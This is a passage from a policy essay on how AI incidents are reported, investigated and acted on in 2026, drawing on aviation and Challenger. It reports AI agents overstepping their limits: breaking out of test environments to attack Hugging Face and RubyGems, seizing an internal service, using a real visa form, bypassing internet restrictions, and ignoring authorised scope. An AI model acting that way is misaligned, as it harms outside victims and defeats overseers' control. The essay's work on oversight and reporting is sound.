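Judging how worrying the attack was would take much more information. Arnold and Llerena collect the questions that experts were asking in July: how hard it was to escape from the test environment, whether the instructions pushed the agents towards cheating, how the safeguards differed from those on public models, how long the attack went on before anyone noticed, and whether anything similar had happened before. OpenAI staff had seen three earlier signs, so an honest answer to the last question would have been the most valuable part of the report, but no state law requires developers to answer it.

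The EU Code asks for more, including the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any safeguard failures. An analyst could use that information to begin estimating how close an event came to disaster, as nuclear regulators do. GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require an outside investigation, and wants one for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

Investigations depend on the evidence that survives, so GovAI would specify which data developers must preserve. It would also require better ways of tracing an agent to its developer. The RubyGems case shows why these are necessary, since the researchers relied partly on package names that contained "oai", a clue that future attackers may not leave.

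### Who receives the report

California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, New York's to an office in its financial regulator, and those under Article 55 to the Commission's AI Office. These bodies differ greatly in expertise, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that states can handle matters of national security. They also find it puzzling that some state laws restrict the sharing of what developers report about internal use, so an agency in Illinois could have an important finding that the federal government knew nothing about.

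The federal government's own capacity is modest. Developers can send voluntary reports to CAISSI, a small centre in the Commerce Department. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. (Delo puts the centre's budget at $15 million.) Critics quoted by the AP worry that its staff now report informally to the White House, which could soften findings that embarrass the industry, though others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money.

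Governments could also share information across borders. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. In September the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but as Delo observes, each government first has to obtain the information from its own companies. An international pilot that Singapore's prime minister put forward in late October is so far only a proposal.

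Reporting rules can easily overlook the victim. California's SB 53 requires developers to report to the state, but not to notify an organisation their agents have attacked. Outside researchers had to tell RubyGems who was responsible for the attack on it.

### What Washington has asked for since October

The federal guidance of 16 October covers much of what the state laws leave out. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that significant uninstructed action by an agent counts as a control incident even if no outsider is harmed. The attacks on Hugging Face and RubyGems appear to qualify, as do Anthropic's visa applications, which began when a practice form failed to load and the model found the real form. The guidance also covers control near-misses.

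The word "uninstructed" narrows the definition considerably. The National Law Review explains that if an outsider hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, the guidance treats the action as instructed. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign would also fall outside the definition, because people directed the attacks. The definition suits loss of control well, but an authority that relied on it alone would receive no reports of misuse. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering adding a part to its general incident-response guide to cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

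The guidance is aimed particularly at powerful, unreleased systems with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Under the guidance, developers should preserve model weights, logs and the actions their controls rejected. People should verify the key facts, and any AI used to cross-check them should come from a different family than the model under investigation. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack would not have met this last standard, because they relied heavily on one of the two models involved.

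In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security executive complains that NIST's guidance is written for developers, although about half of roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. He has a product to sell. The guidance does ask developers to notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised and to share timelines and transcripts with them. But he is right that it gives potential victims little help in protecting themselves, and developers don't have to follow it.

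On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other incidents, the president's Super Intelligence Force declared that notification "is not optional" and that companies must disclose incidents immediately. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement included no penalty or means of enforcement. Delo adds that the task force is not a regulator, and that the accord companies signed with the White House in September neither requires them to notify regulators nor sets deadlines.

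The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The White House said that this process would cover "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", which is wider than the federal guidance. However, the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Two days after the meeting, the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, cited the visa case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has 120 days from 4 October, until 1 February 2027, to submit its recommendations.

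The task force met again on 12 November and heard about progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. So in mid-November American developers had a firm demand from the White House and voluntary guidance from three agencies, but no federal reporting law.

### Too many reports

A wide trigger could leave the authority with too many trivial cases to review. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs. If a developer made 100,000 runs a year under similar conditions and reported every such event, it would send about 8,200 reports. An analyst who read ten a day for 220 working days would get through 2,200, so the authority would need four analysts for this developer alone. A national regulator could afford that, but it would strain an agency with a budget of $10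 million, and a large developer may make far more than 100,000 runs a year.

The bigger worry is that a serious report would look like all the others. A sensible remedy is to ask for two kinds of report. Developers would send a full account of each event in which an agent reached an outside system, obtained credentials or tampered with its own monitoring. They would report minor events as counts in a regular table, much like the aggregated and periodic reports that Arnold and Llerena propose. Arnold and Llerena would also let regulators drop a category of event from the requirements once it is well understood.

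The table should include the number of runs as well as the number of events, so that analysts can calculate each model's rate of events per run.

### Trade secrets and lawsuits

The objection about trade secrets is the easier of the two to answer. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the AI Act requires officials to keep information confidential. A regulator can also tell other developers that agents escaped through a certain kind of misconfiguration without revealing how the model was trained. Some details, such as an unfixed software flaw, need to stay secret for a while.

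Lawsuits are a more serious problem. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer notes that this is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to someone trying to prevent the next incident. American companies can't withhold this information by invoking the constitutional right against self-incrimination, which only individuals have. But they can write less down or let lawyers run the investigation. The National Law Review's article, written by lawyers, recommends having counsel direct investigations where appropriate, so that their contents can stay privileged. This is reasonable advice for a client, but following it makes reports less informative.

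The task force appears to have noticed the problem, but accounts of its response conflict. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report based on Bloomberg's, says the task force asked agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, to encourage AI companies to report them. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) also says the relief is for AI companies whose models carry out attacks. But Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes it as protection for companies that suffer such attacks, and quotes the task force on organisations that until recently had "reasonable protections in place". CNA likewise mentions operators of critical infrastructure who fear legal consequences if they come forward. Geller's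 account seems more likely, since the quotation is about victims. If it is right, the relief would encourage companies that are attacked, such as Hugging Face, to report incidents, but would do little to make OpenAI more candid.

### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

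The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the following year. In 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports, so that pilots would not have to report their own mistakes to their regulator. A pilot, controller or mechanic now describes what happened on a form with a detachable strip for their name. NASA returns the strip as proof of the report and removes identifying details before entering the account in a database that anyone can search.

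The protection has limits. The FAA may not use the report itself to punish the person who filed it. If it learns of the violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives any fine or suspension as long as the person

- reported within ten days
- acted inadvertently
- has had no other violation in the past five years

Accidents, crimes and cases that reveal a lack of competence get no protection.

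The scheme receives around 100,000 reports a year, so the bargain appeals to pilots. A similar scheme for AI employees could have let an OpenAI engineer who was uneasy about the agents' message board in June describe it to a neutral body without accusing a colleague or leaking to a journalist. Whistleblower protection, which CSIS finds in most of the frameworks it compared but not in the RAISE Act, helps people who are ready to confront their employer. Many more people have only seen something odd, and confidential reporting is meant for them.

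Anonymity would be harder in AI, however. Thousands of crews fly similar planes into similar airports, so a report without names could come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a description of several hundred agents attacking a code library would immediately identify the developer, and perhaps the team.

Reports also don't guarantee that anybody acts. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Investigators found voluntary reports of close encounters with helicopters there going back to 2011. Flight data showed 85 occasions in just over three years when an airliner and a helicopter came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

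#### Forgiving a company

AI reporting laws mostly apply to companies, so the closer model is a separate FAA scheme for airlines and other aviation businesses. Under that scheme, a company normally avoids a fine if it discloses its own violation before the FAA finds out, stops it immediately and agrees to a lasting fix.

This scheme failed badly in 2007. Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 planes, then flew them on another 1,451 flights before finishing the inspections. An FAA supervisor who was close to the airline allowed this. Southwest got the benefit of disclosing the violation without having stopped it, and the FAA later sought a fine of $10.2 million.

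GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which would protect AI developers that report early and candidly. The Southwest case suggests that protection should depend on the developer having shut down the agents involved, and that someone other than the official who deals with the company every day should confirm the shutdown. Protection should cover penalties for the reported failure but leave victims free to claim compensation. Otherwise, Hugging Face would in effect have to bear its own losses because OpenAI had reported the failure.

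### Rewarding developers who look

The most damaging flaw in current reporting duties may be that they start only when a company discovers an incident. A company that never reads its models' transcripts discovers no incidents in them, so it has nothing to report and misses no deadline.

Suppose that admitting an incident costs a company C in bad publicity and lost business, and that outsiders have a probability p of tracing the incident to the company if it doesn't look. Suppose also that the law imposes a fine F when an incident comes to light that the company should have found. A company that looks pays C. One that doesn't look pays p(C + F) on average. Looking is therefore cheaper only if

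F > C(1 − p)/p

If an incident has a one-in-four chance of being traced, the fine has to be more than three times the cost of admitting the incident. If admission costs $10 million, the fine has to exceed $30 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and it applies to failing to report an incident, not to failing to look for one. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which could be enough for a large company if the duty to search were clear.

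The formula leaves out the cost of searching and any wish to be safe for its own sake, and Anthropic searched its old transcripts without a legal duty to do so. But the formula shows how GovAI's proposals could work together. If a safe harbour halved the cost of admission, the necessary fine would fall from $30 million to $10 million. Better attribution of agents would have the same effect if it raised p from a quarter to a half, and with both changes almost any fine would be enough.

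Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, the law must also set a minimum standard for the assessment, or companies will do as little as possible. For incidents, the minimum could be reviewing a random sample of transcripts. If one run in a thousand contains an unauthorised action, a developer has to check about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is too many long transcripts for a few people to read, but AI systems can do most of the first pass. An auditor could pick the sample so that the company can't choose favourable transcripts.

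## Deciding what a warning should set off

People with the power to act can receive a warning and still change nothing. When agents took control of an internal service at OpenAI on 4 July, staff investigated, repaired the service and restarted the tests three days later. An incident that causes no harm can mean that a system is dangerous or that it copes well, and people with a schedule to keep tend to choose the second interpretation.

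### How people judge a near miss

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. The mission succeeded in one version of the story, failed in another, and escaped failure by luck in a third. The lucky manager's ratings were similar to the successful manager's, and both differed significantly from those of the manager who failed.

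*How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011) describes the scenario in more detail. In every version, the manager was short of time and skipped the investigation of a possible design flaw. Whether the flaw ruined the mission depended on where the sun happened to be, so any differences in how participants graded the manager reflected luck rather than the manager's decision.

In another experiment, participants drove an imaginary rover on Mars. The forecast gave a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, and such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving on carried a 38% risk of losing the wheels. Half the participants also learned that the rover had survived earlier storms unharmed. About three-quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of those who knew nothing about earlier storms.

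Dillon and Tinsley found that near misses made people feel less at risk, though they did not necessarily lower the probability people would state if asked. A warning that only gives a probability may therefore fail, because a manager can accept that the chance of disaster is 38% and still feel safe enough to go ahead.

Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found a similar result for hurricanes in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*. Participants who were told about an earlier near miss that had done no damage became more optimistic and were less likely to protect themselves than those who had heard nothing or had heard about a near miss with visible harm. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls a near miss "resilient" if people see it as a disaster they avoided, and "vulnerable" if they see it as one that almost happened.

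Describing an incident as a vulnerable near miss may only restore the caution people had before the incident. In the column *Interpreting near misses*, Sandman, a risk communication consultant, reads the research as showing that people who hear the alarming version of a near miss take about as many precautions as people who hear nothing. A regulator who vividly describes how close the Hugging Face attack came to something worse might therefore get no more caution than if the attack had never happened.

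#### When reassurance is reasonable

Sandman also defends the people who feel reassured. Safety professionals usually assume they know roughly how many near misses occur per accident. If each precursor is known to have a 5% chance of escalating, ten more precursors mean a 40% chance of at least one catastrophe. Most other people don't know the ratio, so for them each harmless event is evidence that escalation is rare.

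Suppose somebody has no idea what the escalation probability is and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n harmless precursors, their estimate should be

1/(n + 2)

The estimated chance that the next precursor will cause harm starts at 50%, then falls to about 8% after ten harmless precursors and to 1.6% after sixty. This decline is rational as long as the system stays the same, but people can easily miss a change of model when the product keeps its name.

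#### Organisations that did learn

Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports on a study of data from 1990 to 2007, which found that airlines improved after a near miss if it belonged to a recognised category that people knew had caused accidents before. Regulators can define such a category in advance for catastrophes caused by AI agents, but there has been no earlier catastrophe to make anyone take it seriously.

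Leaders can make some difference to whether people recognise near misses. At NASA, people recognised more of them when managers stressed safety and the importance of the project, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*.

### The O-rings on Challenger

The space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters came in segments, with two rubber O-rings in each joint to hold back the hot gas. Engineers first found a damaged ring after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. Damage recurred over the next four years. Because the joints held each time, NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, came to accept it.

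Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that later investigated, objected to the officials' reasoning. When gas eroded one ring to about a third of the depth at which it would fail, they called this a safety factor of three. But the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so any erosion meant the joint was behaving in a way nobody properly understood.

On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching Challenger in the freezing weather forecast for the next morning. The coldest earlier launch, at 53°F, had produced some of the worst damage to the booster seals. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

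During the argument that night, people compared the temperatures of the flights with damaged rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. The commission later added the flights without damage. Damage had occurred on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

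An AI developer that studies only the runs in which agents misbehaved could make the same mistake. It can't tell whether misbehaviour comes mostly from, say, impossible tasks without also looking at the runs that went well.

Sandman would caution that investigators look for precursors after an accident and nearly always find some, while nobody catalogues similar events that led to nothing. The shuttle had hundreds of other parts whose failure could have destroyed it. But the temperature pattern was already in NASA's records the night before the launch, so hindsight explains only part of why the warning now looks obvious.

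### When acting is worth the cost

Suppose that a pause in training would cost C, a catastrophe would cost L, and the pause would lower the probability of catastrophe by Δp. In terms of expected losses, the pause is worthwhile if

Δp × L > C

If the pause costs $1 billion and the catastrophe $1 trillion, the pause is worth its cost when Δp exceeds 1 in 1,000. It can therefore be justified without proof that a catastrophe is coming, or even a belief that one is likely.

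Δp in this rule is the amount by which the pause would lower the probability of catastrophe, which is easy to confuse with the probability itself. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 500 and pausing would prevent a quarter of such catastrophes, Δp is 1 in 2,000, and the pause isn't worth $1 billion. Pausing may also let a less careful rival take the lead, and any danger this adds reduces Δp.

#### False alarms

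Most alarms about a rare danger are false. Suppose that the danger is real in one month out of 1,000, and that the alarm sounds in 80% of dangerous months and 5% of safe ones. The chance that an alarm is right is then

(0.001 × 0.8) / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.6%

Suppose also that a real danger leads to catastrophe one time in ten, and that a pause prevents half of those catastrophes. Δp is then about 0.0008. With a trillion dollars at stake, each pause saves $0.8 billion on average and costs $1 billion, so a developer that paused at every alarm would lose money.

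Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the average saving to $3.7 billion. The developer could also respond more cheaply by stopping only the affected runs. If that cost $50 million, it would need to prevent only a sixteenth as many catastrophes as the full pause to pay for itself.

False alarms may also lead people to ignore later warnings, though the evidence is mixed. Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina in 1996 after people there had evacuated. Dow and Cutter, whose study Dillon cites, found that these unnecessary evacuations played only a minor role in people's decisions about whether to leave for Hurricane Fran later that year. AI companies may be less tolerant of false alarms, since a pause is far more expensive for them than driving inland is for a family.

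#### Doubtful probabilities

Suppose one analyst puts Δp at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. If the first has a 10% chance of being right, the weighted average is just over 1 in 1,000 and the pause is worthwhile. If that chance is only 5%, the average falls to about 1 in 2,000 and the pause is not worthwhile. The decision then depends on how much to trust the first analyst, which no data can settle.

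The rule is more fragile when the possible losses are very large. If the catastrophe were a thousand times as costly, a Δp of one in a million would be enough to justify an expensive response, and a clever person can make almost any story sound that likely. One sensible defence is to require a documented event or a test result before an expensive response. The rule is much less fragile for cheap responses. A $50 million stop needs a Δp of only 1 in 20,000, and after an attack by hundreds of agents, an analyst would have to be very sure that all was well to reject it.

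A developer's calculation can also differ from society's, because the developer pays for the whole pause but would bear only part of the loss. If it would bear a tenth of the loss, pausing makes financial sense for it only when Δp is at least 1 in 100, which is ten times the right threshold for society as a whole.

### Agreeing on the response beforehand

Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger would fail. A rule against launching outside the tested temperatures would have put the burden of proof on those who wanted to launch. It would also have been written in advance, by people who weren't under pressure to launch the next morning.

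OpenAI could have had a rule that if agents gain administrator control of anything outside their task, every run of that kind stops until a named executive has seen the evidence and approved a restart. The events of 4 July would have triggered it. The executive might still have allowed the tests to continue, but the leaders responsible for incidents would at least have learned about the message board.

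A prearranged stop is also faster. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in 13 hours, which is too little time for a committee to meet and weigh probabilities. The World Internet Conference recommends being ready to hand a system over to human control, reduce its functions, roll it back or shut it down. But fewer than 30% of the countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for limiting what deployed systems may do.

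Rules written in advance cover only the warning signs that somebody foresaw. To catch the others, former CISA head Jen Easterly proposes a weekly council of AI developers and intelligence and security officials in her opinion piece *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026). The council would identify the most dangerous plausible explanation of recent signals and send its assessment to one senior White House official, who could order tests or convene an emergency response. Easterly wants one person in charge because an earlier collaboration she set up at CISA shared information well but lacked regular meetings and consequences.

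Her examples, which include Challenger and the attacks of 11 September 2001, are all cases in which a warning came true, so they can't show how often such a council would raise a false alarm. But a false alarm does little harm if it only leads to more tests, and the decision rule allows many false alarms in that case.

A company can also abandon its rule. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It also reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. The change addresses the worry about rivals, but it weakens the commitment in a close race, when the pressure to skip a safeguard is greatest.

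### Ten incidents put through an escalation test

Governments need similar rules for deciding when an incident calls for an international response. Gomez and colleagues arranged their eight criteria as a flowchart:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does existing law exclude the field, as it often does with military uses?
3. Did a model assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these triggers escalation at once, even without harm.
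4. Does the incident share a root cause with recent ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Has recognised harm occurred, and is it at least level 4 ("severe") on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The researchers then walked ten incidents through the chart and varied the details to see when the result would change.

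| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | The GTG-1002 espionage campaign; sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; Russian-linked websites that fed disinformation into AI training data |
| Alert other countries | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its code |
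| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; military targeting systems; an alleged failure by OpenAI to tell the authorities about a user's violent conversations |

The chart worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as the espionage campaign. It also gave a sensible result for Moltbook, where security researchers had got into the database in under three minutes and obtained 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm followed, but the near-miss criterion covered the harm an attacker could have done.

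In the last of the discarded cases, OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's conversations, and the user later carried out a school shooting. The case failed the first criterion because AI had not caused the shooting. A system for escalating AI incidents can therefore miss failures to act on a warning, which may be the most important failures to learn from.

#### Which triggers failed

Gomez and colleagues identify four faults in the design of current rules. One is that some triggers require confirmed harm, as those in the state laws and the AI Act mostly do. International health rules avoid this by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

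Other triggers apply to one event at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up across many events. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might score 2 or 3 on the severity scale, but together they did far more harm. EU rules for banks address this problem by requiring firms to add up computer failures that share a root cause.

Legal wording can also be impossible to test, because a developer has no instrument that measures "serious harm to a person's health". California's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is clear, but it would exclude a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. The banking rules use more practical figures, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

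The fourth fault is treating continuing harm as a series of events. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trigger that responds to such cases would never switch off. The researchers would instead set a tolerated level and respond to abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud losses. With 500,000 people, chance alone would move the weekly count by only about 700, so even a 1% rise, about 5,000 people, would stand out. It is harder to decide how large a rise matters and to get developers to measure it the same way.

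Only the wait for confirmed harm is mainly a problem for threshold-triggered risks. The other faults mostly hide harms that grow with adoption.

The study is small, and its results depend on judgement. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category, but the researchers escalated both after assessing the incidents in aggregate. Other assessors might have stopped at level 3. The study also didn't include a large sample of routine incidents, so it can't show how many false alarms the criteria would produce in a year.

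### Comparing the clocks

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. The median model to top it has held the lead for about seven weeks.

| Clock | Time |
|---|---|
| Agents at Hugging Face spread from one server to several groups of machines | Under 13 hours |
| OpenAI learned of its part in that attack | 9 days |
| A model leads Epoch's index | About 7 weeks |
| Anthropic found the false murder tip | 72 days |
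| The public learned the cause of a typical 2026 incident | About 3½ months |
| The White House task force has to submit recommendations | 120 days |
| Open-weight models catch up in hacking | 4–7 months |

By the time the public learns what caused a typical incident, the leading model has probably changed twice. A warning that applies only to the model involved is then largely out of date, although people may keep using that model for years. Detection, the decision and the fix must together take less than seven weeks for a response to take effect while a model still leads. OpenAI's nine days would leave about 40 days for the rest, while Anthropic's 72 days would already exceed the limit.

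A warning stays useful for longer if it concerns something that remains when the model is replaced. Agents learned to misuse systems because training rewarded it, and a successor trained in the same way may learn it too. A developer should therefore direct its response at the training method, the test environment or the access that agents get, since banning one version fixes little.

Even slow reporting leaves defenders some time. If the public learns of a new kind of attack after three and a half months, and open models can carry it out after four to seven months, defenders have between two weeks and three and a half months to prepare. Learning of it within nine days would give them at least three and a half months.

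### What the warnings of 2026 set off

On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

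A pause reduces risk while it lasts, because agents that aren't running can't break out. The risk afterwards depends on what the company changed during the pause. On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a wider pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

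GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a warning sign stopping a release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI shelved the release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company withheld a product that customers were expecting because of a problem that had not yet harmed them. But it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The UK AI Security Institute's results on the Zero Energy range show how well GPT-6.2 Astra attacks when told to, but not whether it stays within its task.

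Some changes should last longer than the pauses. OpenAI's expanded monitoring of its models' written reasoning raises the chance of detecting a precursor, if it works as well in practice as the company claims. Anthropic searched its old transcripts and found incidents that nobody had known about, and it can repeat the search.

Other responses began as promises. In September, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. This arrangement could fix a serious weakness of the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI chose which dates outsiders could examine. It will reduce risk only if the evaluators can see unreleased models and report problems to someone outside the company.

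The White House accord of 29 September is weaker because it is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Signing the accord doesn't by itself stop any run, though an auditor with full access could do a lot of good.

Official investigations can compel companies to hand over records, so they may eventually reveal why staff missed the earlier signs. Senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach. Later that month, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed an inquiry into several AI developers. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so the attack should not be credited for it.

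Since October, the federal government has mostly worked on reporting, but its voluntary guidance includes one response that would directly reduce risk. As Hoefer notes, it calls on developers to strengthen their controls before restarting systems after an incident. If OpenAI had followed this advice in full in early July, it would have had to deal with the message board before restarting the tests.

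Developers' incentives to pause may also be changing. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in late October. Shareholders could press it to keep releasing models on schedule, though a listed company that hides a serious incident also risks being sued by its investors. It will become clearer which pressure is stronger the next time a test result gives Anthropic a reason not to release a model.
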